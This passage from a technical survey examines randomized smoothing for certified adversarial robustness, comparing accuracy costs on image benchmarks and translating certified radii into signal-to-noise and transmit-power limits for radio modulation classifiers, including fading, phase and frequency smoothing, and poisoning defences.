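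Results have improved a lot since then. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) put a diffusion denoiser in front of the classifier, searched for noise that still confused the classifier after denoising, and trained the classifier on those cases. The table compares the two sets of results, in per cent.

| Radius | 2019: σ | Clean | Certified | 2025: σ | Clean | Certified |
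|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0.50 | 79 | 74 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57 | 37 | 0.50 | 79 | 64 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44 | 12 | 1.00 | 68 | 29 |

The 2025 figures come from only 100 images, so each has a 95 per cent margin of error of about nine points. Part of the improvement comes from stronger classifiers, which would also have scored higher without smoothing. The accuracy gap between a smoothed classifier and an unsmoothed one from the same period is a fairer measure of smoothing's effect.

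The unsmoothed baseline for 2019 comes from Mohapatra and colleagues, who found a median accuracy of 78 per cent across the ImageNet classes, 21 points above the smoothed result at σ = 0.50. For the 2025 baseline, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) gives 88.6 per cent for BEiT-large, a larger relative of the classifier that Hedayatnia and colleagues used. The gap has therefore fallen from 21 points to about 10 at σ = 0.50, and from 34 to 21 at σ = 1.00. By this rough measure, newer methods have recovered about half the loss at the lower noise level and two-fifths at the higher one.

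At radius 1, an off-the-shelf denoiser and classifier certified 54 per cent of images. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images raised this to 59 per cent, and training on the worst cases raised it to 64 per cent. Plain smoothing has hardly improved. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, a ResNet smoothed at σ = 0.50 still certified only 56 per cent of images at the small radius of 0.14. Dhar and colleagues, who build randomness into the network, reported clean accuracies of 72.3 per cent at σ = 0.25 and 69.2 per cent at σ = 0.50, both below the 2025 denoising result.

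A denoiser cannot remove the cost entirely because it has to guess the noise. If the true noise is $\sigma z$ and the denoiser's estimate is $\sigma\hat z$, the classifier receives

$$x+\sigma(z-\hat z).$$

The error left in the image would grow in proportion to the noise level σ even if the denoiser were equally accurate at every level. In practice, denoising also becomes harder as the noise hides more of the image.

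Small differences between published results deserve little weight. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that certified robustness varies between training runs that differ only in random seed, and that this variation is larger than most improvements claimed for new methods. Runs that did better than average on one test set did not always do so on a second. An engineer comparing noise levels should therefore train several networks at each level.

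### Some classes lose far more than others

Overall accuracy can hide large differences between classes. Mohapatra and colleagues measured these differences on CIFAR-10, using the same σ for noise augmentation and for the vote. They report two mean radii, one that counts misclassified inputs as zero and one that covers only correctly classified inputs. Dividing the first by the second gives the approximate overall accuracy, which the table includes.

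| σ | Mean radius, all inputs | Mean radius, correct inputs | Overall accuracy (%) | Worst class (%) | Best class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 82 | 67.8 | 93.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 75 | 55.4 | 89.2 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 64 | 42.4 | 81.9 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.07 | 47 | 20.8 | 72.8 |
| 1.50 | 0.44 | 1.25 | 35 | 9.8 | 61.2 |
| 2.00 | 0.38 | 1.40 | 27 | 5.4 | 53.2 |
| 3.00 | 0.32 | 1.80 | 18 | 1.2 | 41.0 |

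The mean certified radius over all inputs peaks near σ = 0.50. Beyond that, the extra radius on inputs the classifier still gets right no longer makes up for those it no longer gets right. The accuracy gap between the best and worst classes doubles from 26 percentage points at σ = 0.12 to 52 at σ = 1.00. The classifier did badly on cats at both noise levels, recognising 67 per cent of them at σ = 0.12 and 22 per cent at σ = 1.00, where it still recognised 68 per cent of ships.

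Without noisy training, accuracy differs greatly between classes. At σ = 0.25, at least eight of the ten classes had zero accuracy, while the best had 72 per cent. At σ = 0.50, the best class reached 98 per cent because the network gave almost every noisy image that class's label. Noisy training reduces the imbalance but does not reliably remove it. With 50 noisy copies of each training example at σ = 0.50, the worst class again had zero accuracy.

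### Why bounded regions shrink

Mohapatra and colleagues trace the imbalance to the geometry of the classes. Suppose the input is a single number and the base classifier returns class A between −1 and 1 and class B everywhere else. At an input $x$, class A's share of the votes is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1-x}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{-1-x}{\sigma}\right).$$

The smoothed classifier returns A wherever more than half of the noisy inputs fall in A, the interval from −1 to 1. At $x=1$, half the noise moves the input right, into B, and a little of the noise to the left carries it past −1, also into B. Slightly less than half of the noisy inputs therefore fall in A at this edge, so the boundary moves inwards.

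| σ | A's share of votes at $x=0$ | Smoothed region of A | Certified radius at $x=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | −1.00 to 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 1.0 | 68% | −0.93 to 0.93 | 0.48 |
| 1.25 | 58% | −0.74 to 0.74 | 0.24 |
| 1.4 | 52% | −0.48 to 0.48 | 0.09 |
| 1.5 | 49.5% | none | none |

If class A's inputs are evenly spread over the interval, its accuracy falls from 93 per cent at σ = 1 to 48 per cent at σ = 1.4, and reaches zero just below σ = 1.5. Class B's accuracy does not fall, because its region grows as A's shrinks.

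The certified radius at the centre is also largest at an intermediate noise level. At σ = 0.1 the vote is practically unanimous, but 10,000 votes cannot certify a radius above 0.32. The radius is about 0.85 at σ = 0.5, and at higher noise levels it falls as the region shrinks. The mean radius on CIFAR-10 rises and falls for the same two reasons.

In higher dimensions, a smaller σ is enough to make a bounded class region disappear. Mohapatra and colleagues calculated that if class A fills a ball of radius 1, its smoothed region disappears at σ = 0.65 in 3 dimensions and at σ = 0.14 in 50. Once the typical length of the noise, $\sigma\sqrt d$, exceeds the ball's radius, most noisy copies of even the central point land outside the ball. For the radio window, which has 256 numbers, a ball of radius 1 disappears at about σ = 0.063.

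All clean unit-energy windows lie at distance 1 from the origin. If a network assigned a class only to inputs within that distance, smoothing would eliminate the class completely at σ = 0.063, where the noise has as much energy as the signal. Noise augmentation helps by training the network to extend each class's region to the noisy copies. But this extension does not exactly cancel the shrinkage from smoothing, and at high σ some classes expand into their neighbours' regions.

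Smoothing can also shrink unbounded decision regions. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that it moves the tip of a sufficiently narrow cone inward by a distance proportional to σ. With two classes, any cone narrower than a half-space is narrow enough. A half-space, which is the decision region of a linear classifier, does not shrink.

### Mean certified radius can favour a worse classifier

Many papers summarise a smoothed classifier by its mean certified radius over all test inputs, usually called the average certified radius. In the CIFAR-10 table, this score is almost the same at σ = 0.50 and σ = 1.00, although the classifier at σ = 1.00 makes many more mistakes and has only half the accuracy on its worst class.

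Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, give a more extreme example. They compare a constant classifier, which always returns the same class and so is right half the time on a balanced two-class problem, with one that returns the correct class on 90 per cent of the noisy copies of every input. With σ = 1 and 50 votes, the constant classifier has the higher mean radius, 0.565 against 0.544. With 100 votes, the other classifier has the higher mean radius, 0.756 against 0.750. From 200 votes onwards, the constant classifier's mean radius is always higher, because its vote is always unanimous and its radius grows without limit as the number of votes rises.

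The cause is the shape of $\Phi^{-1}$. Raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds $0.76\sigma$ to an input's radius, about as much as raising it from zero to 0.78 on an input the classifier previously got wrong. Raising it from zero to 0.49 adds nothing. A training method can therefore improve its score by raising $p_A$ on easy inputs and neglecting hard ones.

Sun and colleagues found that, compared with plain noise augmentation on CIFAR-10, the published training methods they tested left more inputs with $p_A$ near 1 and more with $p_A$ near zero, and had lower clean accuracy. To test whether favouring easy inputs raises the mean certified radius, they changed noise augmentation to discard hard examples, sample easy ones more often and push the votes on them closer to unanimity. This gave the highest mean radius reported on CIFAR-10 at the time.

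They recommend reporting the whole distribution of $p_A$ over the test set instead, because a reader can calculate certified accuracy at any radius from it. For a particular application, the useful figures are clean accuracy and certified accuracy at the required radius, both overall and for the worst class.

### Is the loss inherent to robustness?

Some researchers hold that any robust classifier must give up accuracy, whatever method produces it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states a theorem of this kind for some data, where a classifier can be very accurate by combining many weak features but every robust classifier has to ignore those features.

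Suppose an example has 900 features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other. A single feature identifies the class 54 per cent of the time, while the average of all 900 does so 99.9 per cent of the time. An attacker who shifts each of these features by 0.2 can make them look exactly like those of the other class. If the only other feature is a +1 or −1 that matches the class 90 per cent of the time, no classifier can be more than 90 per cent accurate against this attacker.

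The example depends on limiting the attacker's change to each feature, as the ℓ∞ norm does. In the ℓ2 norm, the attack has length 6, and an attacker allowed that much could also reverse the strong feature, which takes a change of length 2. The theorem shows that a trade-off can be inherent for some data, but not that ℓ2 robustness on photographs or radio signals requires one.

Certified defences that use no noise can also lose clean accuracy when trained for a larger radius. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks whose output can never change by more than the input does, so the leading class's margin gives a radius directly. On ImageNet, their largest network had a clean accuracy of 57.0 per cent when trained for a radius of 0.14, with 41.2 per cent certified at that radius. When they trained it for a radius of 1, clean accuracy fell to 41.0 per cent and certified accuracy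 was 22.4 per cent.

The loss in clean accuracy could still reflect the limits of present networks rather than of robustness itself. In the same paper, on a 400-class subset of ImageNet, quadrupling the network's width raised clean accuracy from 40.5 to 51.7 per cent and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent. The two could not have risen together if the loss were at its theoretical minimum.

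Whether a robust classifier exists depends on how far apart the classes are. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) builds on a theorem by Pal and colleagues that makes this precise. Suppose all but a share $\delta$ of each class lies in its own small set, and at most a share $\gamma$ of any class lies within $2\epsilon$ of another class's set. A classifier that picks the nearest set then has an error of at most $\delta+\gamma$ under every perturbation of length up to $\epsilon$. When the classes are well separated, a classifier can therefore be robust with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

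Even then, smoothing can lose accuracy. Gao and colleagues proved that enough noise rules out some labellings that a network could otherwise fit. Smoothing can also fail to certify much of a classifier's robustness. At the centre of the ball in 256 dimensions, the unsmoothed classifier withstands every perturbation shorter than the ball's radius, but smoothing with 10,000 votes certifies less than a fifth of that distance, whatever the value of σ.

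Both explanations are therefore partly right, but the recovery on ImageNet shows that much of the loss in 2019 was avoidable. Existing certificates also limit how much of the remaining loss can be inherent. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 64 per cent of their images at radius 1, so at most about 36 per cent of such images can be impossible for any classifier to classify robustly at that radius, subject to the nine-point margin of error.

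### What the noise does to a radio signal

For signals, the cost appears as a lower SNR at the classifier's input. The smoothing noise is independent of the noise the receiver has already picked up, so their energies add. If the signal in a window of $d$ numbers has energy $E$, then

$$\frac{1}{\text{SNR}_{\text{after}}}=\frac{1}{\text{SNR}_{\text{before}}}+\frac{d\sigma^2}{E},$$

with both SNRs as plain ratios, not decibels.

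A window with signal energy 1 and an SNR of 10 dB already contains noise with energy 0.1. Smoothing noise 10 dB below the signal adds another 0.1, which corresponds to σ = 0.02 for 256 numbers. This doubles the noise energy to 0.2 and lowers the SNR to 7 dB, so the base classifier has to recognise each noisy copy at 7 dB. It can get some copies wrong without changing the smoothed classifier's answer, as long as the correct class still receives the most votes.

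The next table gives the SNR after smoothing for three received signals, with the largest radius that 10,000 votes can certify.

| σ | From 18 dB | From 10 dB | From 0 dB | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 13.8 dB | 9.0 dB | −0.1 dB | 0.03 |
| 0.02 | 9.3 dB | 6.9 dB | −0.4 dB | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 1.8 dB | 1.3 dB | −2.1 dB | 0.16 |
| 0.10 | −4.1 dB | −4.2 dB | −5.5 dB | 0.32 |

Smoothing lowers the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of strong signals the most. At σ = 0.05 the smoothing noise dominates, so an 18 dB signal ends up with an SNR barely higher than that of a 10 dB signal. An engineer can estimate the loss of accuracy before training anything by looking up an existing classifier's accuracy at the reduced SNR. The estimate is rough because the smoothed classifier's vote can correct some errors and a network trained on the noisier signals may do better. In some radio experiments,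 slight noise even raised accuracy.

Smoothing should reduce accuracy first on signals with dense constellations. A constellation is the set of amplitude and phase combinations that a modulation scheme uses, drawn as points in the I/Q plane. At equal average power, 64-QAM fits 64 points into roughly the area that QPSK uses for four, so neighbouring points are much closer together. With an average symbol energy of 1, half the distance between neighbours is 0.71 for QPSK, 0.32 for 16-QAM and 0.15 for 64-QAM.

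With one sample per symbol, noise has a standard deviation of 0.22 in each of the I and Q directions at an SNR of 10 dB, and 0.32 at 7 dB. In either direction, the chance that noise moves a QPSK point more than halfway to its neighbour rises from 0.1 to 1.3 per cent. For inner points, it rises from 16 to 32 per cent in 16-QAM and from 49 to 63 per cent in 64-QAM. Real windows have 8 to 16 samples per symbol, and averaging over them makes every scheme easier to recognise. But averaging reduces both kinds of noise equally, so the 3 dB loss remains and 64-QAM is still the most vulnerable to noise.

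Some of this loss would affect any defence. Moving each symbol of a 64-QAM signal to the nearest 16-QAM point produces a valid 16-QAM signal and shifts a unit-energy window by a distance of about 0.22. No classifier can therefore label both windows correctly and certify a radius above 0.11 for both. For 16-QAM and QPSK, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.23.

Once noise makes two modulation schemes look alike, a classifier may label both as one of them. Accuracy then stays high for that scheme and falls towards zero for the other, much as it did for the cat class on CIFAR-10. Accuracy averaged over all modulations would hide this, so an engineer choosing σ needs the accuracy for each modulation at each SNR.

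## What a certified radius means at a radio receiver

A certified radius is a length in the units of the classifier's input, but radio engineers plan in terms of power. To compare the two, divide the radius by the length of the received window and express the result in decibels:

$$\text{PSR}=20\log_{10}\frac{R}{\|x\|_2}.$$

Dividing the certified radius by the signal's norm and converting to decibels gives the largest perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) that the certificate covers. The QPSK window from the earlier example has norm 1 and a certified radius of 0.061, which gives −24.3 dB. A perturbation with less than about 1/270 of the signal's energy cannot change the classifier's answer. Doubling the radius adds 6 dB. Many radio papers, including *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* by Zhang and colleagues, instead report the signal-to-perturbation ratio, which in decibels is the PSR with its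 sign reversed.

The norm has to be that of the window as the classifier receives it. For RML2016.10a this is apparently not 1, despite the unit-energy scaling that O'Shea and West describe. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, report that changing every I and Q value by 0.002 produces a perturbation about 10 dB below the signal. Its norm is $0.002\times16=0.032$, so the windows must have a norm of about 0.1. Scaling each window so that the magnitudes of its 128 samples add up to 1 would give roughly this value. On such windows a radius of 0.061 covers attacks up to −4.3 dB relative to the signal. Assuming unit energy would understate this protection by 20 dB, and smoothing noise chosen for unit-energy windows would be 20 dB too strong. The examples below assume that the windows have norm 1.

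### The noise level the classifier must tolerate

An engineer can work backwards from the attack to the noise. Write the radius as $R=z\sigma$, where $z$ is $\Phi^{-1}$ of the lower bound on $p_A$. The smoothing noise has average energy $d\sigma^2$, where $d$ is the number of real inputs, so the ratio of signal to smoothing noise is

$$\frac{\|x\|_2^2}{d\sigma^2}=\frac{z^2\|x\|_2^2}{d\,R^2}.$$

In decibels, this becomes

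$$\text{SNR}=-\text{PSR}+20\log_{10}z-10\log_{10}d.$$

With 10,000 votes, $z$ cannot exceed 3.2. For $d=256$, the last two terms then add up to −14 dB. Certifying an attack 10 dB below the signal therefore takes a near-unanimous vote at an SNR of about −4 dB, and certifying one 20 dB below takes the same vote at +6 dB. If fewer votes agree, the same radius needs more noise:

| PSR to certify | SNR if all votes agree | SNR if 99% agree | SNR if 90% agree |
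|---|---|---|---|
| −10 dB | −4.0 dB | −7.2 dB | −12.3 dB |
| −20 dB | 6.0 dB | 2.8 dB | −2.3 dB |
| −30 dB | 16.0 dB | 12.8 dB | 7.7 dB |

The table gives a quick test of feasibility. The engineer runs a noise-trained network at each SNR in a row and checks whether the correct class reaches the share of votes at the top of the column. The test is passed if it does so for at least one SNR in the row. The table leaves out the receiver's own noise, which makes the task harder. If a window arrives at 10 dB and the smoothing noise is 6 dB below the signal, the network has to classify it at an overall SNR of 4.6 dB.

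Some modulations are still workable at an SNR of −4 dB. Averaging over the 8 to 16 samples in each symbol would raise the SNR to between 5 and 8 dB per symbol, which is enough for QPSK. But at 7 dB, about 86 per cent of the time, noise moves an inner 64-QAM point more than halfway to a neighbour in the I direction, the Q direction or both. The window also holds at most 16 symbols.

For dense constellations, a certificate at −10 dB is impossible in any case. The limits from the previous section, 0.11 for telling 16-QAM from 64-QAM and 0.23 for telling QPSK from 16-QAM, correspond to −19.2 and −12.8 dB. In *SafeAMC*, Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2022) similarly concluded from experiments that a perturbation 20 dB below the signal can turn 16-QAM into 64-QAM or the reverse, so no defence could distinguish the two better than chance. They suggested setting a separate perturbation limit for each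 modulation, and an engineer should set the required radius separately for each modulation too.

### Longer windows

Longer windows appear harder to certify under this formula. The 1,024-sample windows of RML2018.01A have $d=2{,}048$, so certifying against an attack at a PSR of −10 dB takes a near-unanimous vote at an SNR of −13 dB, compared with −4 dB for 128-sample windows. At a fixed PSR, an attack on a window eight times as long has eight times as much energy, so the smoothing noise has to be stronger to mask it.

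A longer window also gives the classifier more samples to average. The ratio of the whole window's energy to the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is $z^2\|x\|_2^2/R^2$, which does not depend on $d$ when the PSR is fixed. A detector choosing between two fully known waveforms, separated by a fixed fraction of their norm, would therefore do equally well at either window length, because averaging would recover exactly the 9 dB that the formula subtracts.

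A modulation classifier has no copy of the transmitted data, so it gains less from a longer window than a receiver that has one. QPSK and 16-QAM have the same average power and first differ in their fourth-order statistics. When noise dominates, halving the SNR therefore reduces the evidence in each symbol by a factor approaching 16, so eight times as many symbols cannot make up for an eightfold fall in SNR. Longer windows help most when each symbol is still fairly clear, or when the signal contains a known pattern to match.

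### From received energy to transmit power

Attackers choose what they transmit, and the channel determines what arrives. Kim and colleagues model the received window as

$$y=Hx+H'\delta+n,$$

where $x$ is the legitimate transmission, $\delta$ the attacker's, and $n$ the receiver's noise. The matrices $H$ and $H'$ describe the two channels. Without the attack, the receiver would have recorded $Hx+n$, so the certificate applies to the remaining term, the received perturbation. The answer is safe whenever

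$$\|H'\delta\|_2<R,$$

with $R$ in the same units as $y$. It makes no difference whether the attacker knows the network, the window or the channel, because the certificate covers every perturbation that satisfies the inequality.

To turn this into a limit on transmit energy, let $\|H'\|$ be the channel's largest gain, the most by which it can multiply the length of any signal. Then $\|H'\delta\|_2\le\|H'\|\,\|\delta\|_2$, and the certificate covers every transmission with

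$$\|\delta\|_2^2<\frac{R^2}{\|H'\|^2}.$$

Kim and colleagues' attacker has a power budget, which limits the left-hand side. In their model the channel multiplies each sample by its own gain, so $\|H'\|$ is the largest gain. For a channel with echoes, $\|H'\|$ is the largest singular value of the channel matrix.

For the certificate to hold, the attacker's transmit power in decibels must be below the sum of the received signal power, the certified PSR and the path loss from attacker to receiver. Suppose the legitimate signal arrives at −70 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt), the certified PSR is −24.3 dB and the path loss is 80 dB, about the loss over 100 metres of free space at 2.4 GHz. The limit is then −14.3 dBm, or 0.04 milliwatts. A device transmitting 100 milliwatts, typical for Wi-Fi, would have to be at least about 5 kilometres away. This radius therefore protects against faint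 or distant attackers, but not against an ordinary transmitter nearby.

### Why fading makes the limit probabilistic

Path loss is only an average. When a signal reaches the receiver as many echoes and no direct path, the echoes sometimes reinforce and sometimes cancel one another. Rayleigh fading describes this case, and Kim and colleagues assume it for the attacker's channel. If the gain stays constant over a window, the received perturbation energy follows an exponential distribution. With mean $m$, the probability that it reaches the certified limit is

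$$\mathbb{P}\left(\|H'\delta\|_2^2\ge R^2\right)=e^{-R^2/m}.$$

An attacker whose average received energy is $R^2$ exceeds that limit in 37 per cent of fades. To reduce this share to 1 per cent, the average has to be 6.6 dB below the limit.

The legitimate signal may also fade, which raises the PSR just as a stronger attack does. If both links have independent Rayleigh fading and the certified PSR is $t$ (as a plain ratio), an attacker with average PSR $\rho$ exceeds it with probability $1/(1+t/\rho)$. This requires much larger margins.

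| Share of fades over the limit | Margin if only the attack fades | Margin if both signals fade |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 dB | 9.5 dB |
| 1% | 6.6 dB | 20.0 dB |
| 0.1% | 8.4 dB | 30.0 dB |

The last column is optimistic, because a faded window has a lower SNR and will usually have a smaller certified PSR. Obstacles add further uncertainty, which Kim and colleagues model with a lognormal factor of parameter 8. If this is a standard deviation in decibels, as is usual, 1% of attacker positions have a channel at least 18.6 dB better than the median.

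These probabilities assume that the attacker does not choose when or where to transmit based on the channel. An attacker who can measure the channel may transmit only when it is strong, or move to a better position. For a security claim, the engineer should therefore use the smallest path loss that an attacker could obtain, for example from the nearest place open to the public, and should not rely on fading to weaken the attack.

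### What attackers have achieved over modelled channels

Kim and colleagues tested their attacks in simulation, using VT-CNN2 and RML2016.10a at an SNR of 10 dB. At low power, an attack designed without accounting for the channel lowered accuracy only slightly, because the channel changed the phase and strength of each sample. Attacks that accounted for a known channel lowered accuracy substantially. Knowing the channel helped the attacker more than knowing the exact window. One universal perturbation, built from 40 previously recorded windows for a known channel, lowered accuracy more than attacks whose designer knew only the channel's distribution.

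A perturbation designed for one receiver had no effect on a second receiver with a different channel. One designed for both channels together fooled both classifiers with a single transmission. This kind of coordination does not affect the certificates, because each receiver has its own $H'$ and radius, and its answer is safe if the perturbation it receives is shorter than that radius.

The simulations assumed that the perturbation arrived synchronized with the legitimate signal. In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems*, Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues (2021) designed perturbations for an attacker who knows neither the incoming signal nor the phase rotation on the way to the receiver. The attacker picks at random from a very large set of universal perturbations. This lowered accuracy on modulation recognition from 69 to 23 per cent, even when the receiver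 tried to estimate and subtract the perturbation. Against the same defence, a single fixed perturbation lowered accuracy only to 67 per cent.

Later experiments give a better idea of how small a perturbation needs to be. The table shows results from Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler and from Maroto and colleagues, converted to PSR. The VT-CNN2 results are for RML2016.10a at an SNR of 16 dB, and the ResNet results are for RML2018.01A across all its SNR levels.

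| Classifier | Attacker's knowledge of it | PSR | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VT-CNN2 | Complete | −15.7 dB | about 80% | 17% |
| VT-CNN2 | Design but not weights | −15.7 dB | about 80% | 44% |
| VT-CNN2 | None; different type of network | −14.6 dB | about 80% | 63% |
| ResNet | Complete | −20 dB | 61% | 18% |
| ResNet | Complete | −25 dB | 61% | 25% |

Channel noise and timing errors weaken these attacks but do not stop them. When Maroto and colleagues added channel noise 20 dB below the signal after the attack, ResNet accuracy at −20 dB rose from 18 to 25 per cent. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler found that timing mattered more. On RML2016.10a, a weak perturbation misaligned with the signal by more than ten samples did about as much harm as random noise of the same power.

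To be useful against such attacks, a certificate for the ResNet has to reach at least −25 dB, which requires near-unanimous votes at an SNR of 2 dB with windows of 1,024 samples. A better target is the weakest interference the receiver can detect. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler cite a detector that can find interference 10 dB below the signal, and treat anything weaker as hidden. A certificate at −24 dB would then leave a 14 dB range of perturbations that the receiver can't detect and the certificate doesn't cover. Detection may also be less reliable than that threshold implies. Bahramali and colleagues trained their perturbations to resemble Gaussian noise, which lowered the score of a network trained to spot them from 0.99 to 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing.

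### Changes that move a signal outside the ball

Some changes move a signal a long way in the ℓ2 norm without changing its modulation. For example, rotating every sample by an angle $\theta$ moves the window by $2\sin(\theta/2)$ times its ℓ2 norm. A quarter turn is equivalent to adding a perturbation 3 dB stronger than the signal.

A third party who can only add a signal would need that much power, and exact knowledge of the waveform, to rotate someone else's transmission. An attacker who relays the signal, or who is the transmitter, can rotate it without that extra power. Ordinary channels and oscillators also change a signal's phase and frequency. A certificate computed on the window as received remains valid, because the ball is centred on the altered signal. However, a certificate for a recorded window gives little assurance about the same transmission at another phase or frequency.

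For the unit-energy window with $R=0.061$, the ball covers only a small amount of each change, as the table shows. The time-shift figures assume eight samples per symbol and a flat spectrum.

| Change | Typical movement | Amount inside the ball | Other certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase rotation | 1.41 for 90° | 3.5° | Yes, for every angle |
| Frequency offset | 1.41 for 7.8 kHz | 130 Hz | Yes, over a limited range |
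| Gain change | 0.41 for 3 dB | 0.5 dB | Yes |
| Time shift | 0.23 for one sample | 0.27 samples | Yes, with extra recorded samples |
| Stronger transmitter or jamming | 1 at equal power | PSR of −24.3 dB | None without a power limit |
| Poisoned training data | Does not move the input | None | Yes, for a limited number of examples |

A frequency offset of 7.8 kHz rotates the phase by one full cycle over a 128-microsecond window. At a carrier frequency of 2.4 GHz, that offset is an error of about three parts per million.

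### Smoothing over the transformation

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) develops certificates for changes of this kind in images. Its method, transformation-specific smoothing, randomises the parameter of the transformation instead of the input numbers. To certify against changes of brightness, for instance, the classifier votes on copies with randomly altered brightness. The proof then compares two distributions of a single parameter, so the certificate doesn't depend on how far the image moves in the ℓ2 norm.

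The basic version needs a transformation that the authors call resolvable. If $\phi(x,\alpha)$ is the input transformed by an amount $\alpha$, applying the transformation twice must be the same as applying it once with a suitable parameter. The simplest case is additive:

$$\phi(\phi(x,\alpha),\beta)=\phi(x,\alpha+\beta).$$

If the random parameter is Gaussian with standard deviation $\tau$, the usual randomized smoothing argument applies in one dimension. For two classes, the answer is then certified for every $|\alpha|<\tau\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

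Brightness changes and Gaussian blur satisfy this condition for images, but rotation does not. Turning a picture by 15° twice gives slightly different pixels from turning it by 30° once, because each turn interpolates between pixels. The condition is easier to meet for radio signals. Rotating the phase of I/Q samples multiplies each complex sample by a fixed factor, without interpolation, so the angles add exactly. Frequency offsets also add exactly. A gain change multiplies the signal by $e^k$, as a contrast change does in *TSS*, and successive values of $k$ add.

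Suppose a receiver applies random frequency offsets with a standard deviation of 1 kHz and the correct class gets 99 per cent of the votes. The certificate then covers any offset up to 2.3 kHz, whereas the ℓ2 ball contains only offsets up to 130 Hz. The network must be trained to recognise signals with such offsets.

For phase, the receiver can rotate each copy of the signal by an angle drawn uniformly from the whole circle. Rotating the input then leaves the distribution of votes unchanged, so the certificate covers every angle. The receiver can also add Gaussian noise to the same copies and keep the full radius $R$ against added perturbations. This works because the random rotation counts as part of the base classifier, which may be random, and because rotating Gaussian noise does not change its distribution. An attacker who rotates the signal by any angle and adds a perturbation shorter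 than $R$ therefore cannot change the answer.

Frequency smoothing also combines with additive noise, but the two protections share a budget. An offset of $f$ and a perturbation $\delta$ are together harmless if

$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{f}{\tau}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)^2}<\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

Time shifts need more care, because new samples enter the window at one end as others leave at the other. *TSS* makes image shifts additive by reflecting the image at its edges. A radio receiver can instead record a longer stretch of signal and shift the window within it. The number of whole-sample shifts in a given range is finite, so the receiver can also check them all.

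Fractional delays require interpolation, and the engineer can handle them with the method that Li, Rimanic and colleagues developed for image rotation. The engineer certifies the signal at a grid of delays with ordinary Gaussian noise, then proves that the signal at every delay in between lies within the certified radius of a grid point with the same answer. A radius of 0.061 covers about a quarter of a sample on either side, so roughly two grid points per sample are enough. Each grid point needs its own vote and a share of the failure probability. The method takes a lot of computation, but it scales to ImageNet, where it certified 30.4 per cent of images against any rotation of up to 30° either way.

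*GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to image changes that are not resolvable, including pixelation and non-Gaussian blurs, though with lower certified accuracy. Multipath echoes resemble a general blur, so they are probably among the harder radio effects to certify. A certificate covers only the transformations included in its proof.

### Jamming and poisoned training data

No certificate can cover a transmitter of unlimited power, because such a transmitter can drown out the legitimate signal or replace it with a different valid one. The receiver can often tolerate ordinary jamming whose norm exceeds the certified radius $R$ but falls short of that extreme, because the jamming is random. The certificate does not prove this, however, and jamming may still force the receiver to abstain.

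Poisoning the training data changes the network itself, so the smoothed classifier may favour the wrong class by a wide margin and still have a large, valid radius. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier attack that inserted phase-shifted examples into a modulation classifier's training data and later used the phase shift as a trigger. Smoothing over phase might disrupt that trigger, but it does not guarantee protection against altered training data.

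A different vote can provide a guarantee against poisoned training data. The engineer assigns each training example to one of many networks by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the other examples, trains the networks separately, and returns their most common answer. One added or altered example can then affect at most two networks, the one it left and the one it joined. If the leading class is ahead by more than four times as many votes as there are poisoned examples, the answer cannot change. Each network has less data to learn from, so this protection also reduces accuracy.

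### Gain control and the place to add noise

A receiver processes a signal before the classifier gets it. Automatic gain control, for example, amplifies weak signals and turns down strong ones to fit the range of the digital converter. The certified radius applies at the point where the receiver adds the smoothing noise. Fixed processing after that point leaves the guarantee valid. But as Khilji and colleagues point out, extending the guarantee to the signal before earlier processing requires a proven bound on how far apart that processing can move two inputs.

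For scaling each window to unit energy, the bound is simple. If a perturbation has a fraction $r<1$ of the window's length, it can turn the window's direction by an angle of at most $\arcsin r$. A radius $R$ on the scaled window therefore covers every received perturbation with

$$\frac{\|H'\delta\|_2}{\|Hx+n\|_2}<R\sqrt{1-\frac{R^2}{4}},$$

as long as $R$ is below 1.41. At $R=0.1$ the right-hand side is 0.0999, so the scaling costs almost nothing. It also removes any constant gain change completely, with no need to smooth over gain.

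Scaling each window before adding noise of fixed σ is valid by the bound above. Adding noise in proportion to each window's measured strength has the same practical effect, but it makes σ depend on the input, which the smoothing theorem does not allow. Similarly, if an equaliser or filter placed before the noise can amplify some frequencies by a factor of $G$, the engineer must divide the certified radius by $G$.

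Rounding in the digital converter also uses up part of the radius. If the rounding step is $q$ in the units of the scaled window, rounding can increase the distance between two 256-number windows by up to $16q$. For a converter whose range is four times the signal's typical value in each direction, this limit is 0.002 at 12 bits and 0.031 at 8 bits, the latter being half of the example radius. An attacker could increase this effect by sending a strong burst just before the window, so that the gain control turns the signal down. A 20 dB reduction would raise the 12-bit figure to 0.02. Clipping never increases the distance between two windows.

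The receiver's own thermal noise cannot replace the smoothing noise, because each window contains only one draw of thermal noise and a vote requires many fresh draws added to the same window.

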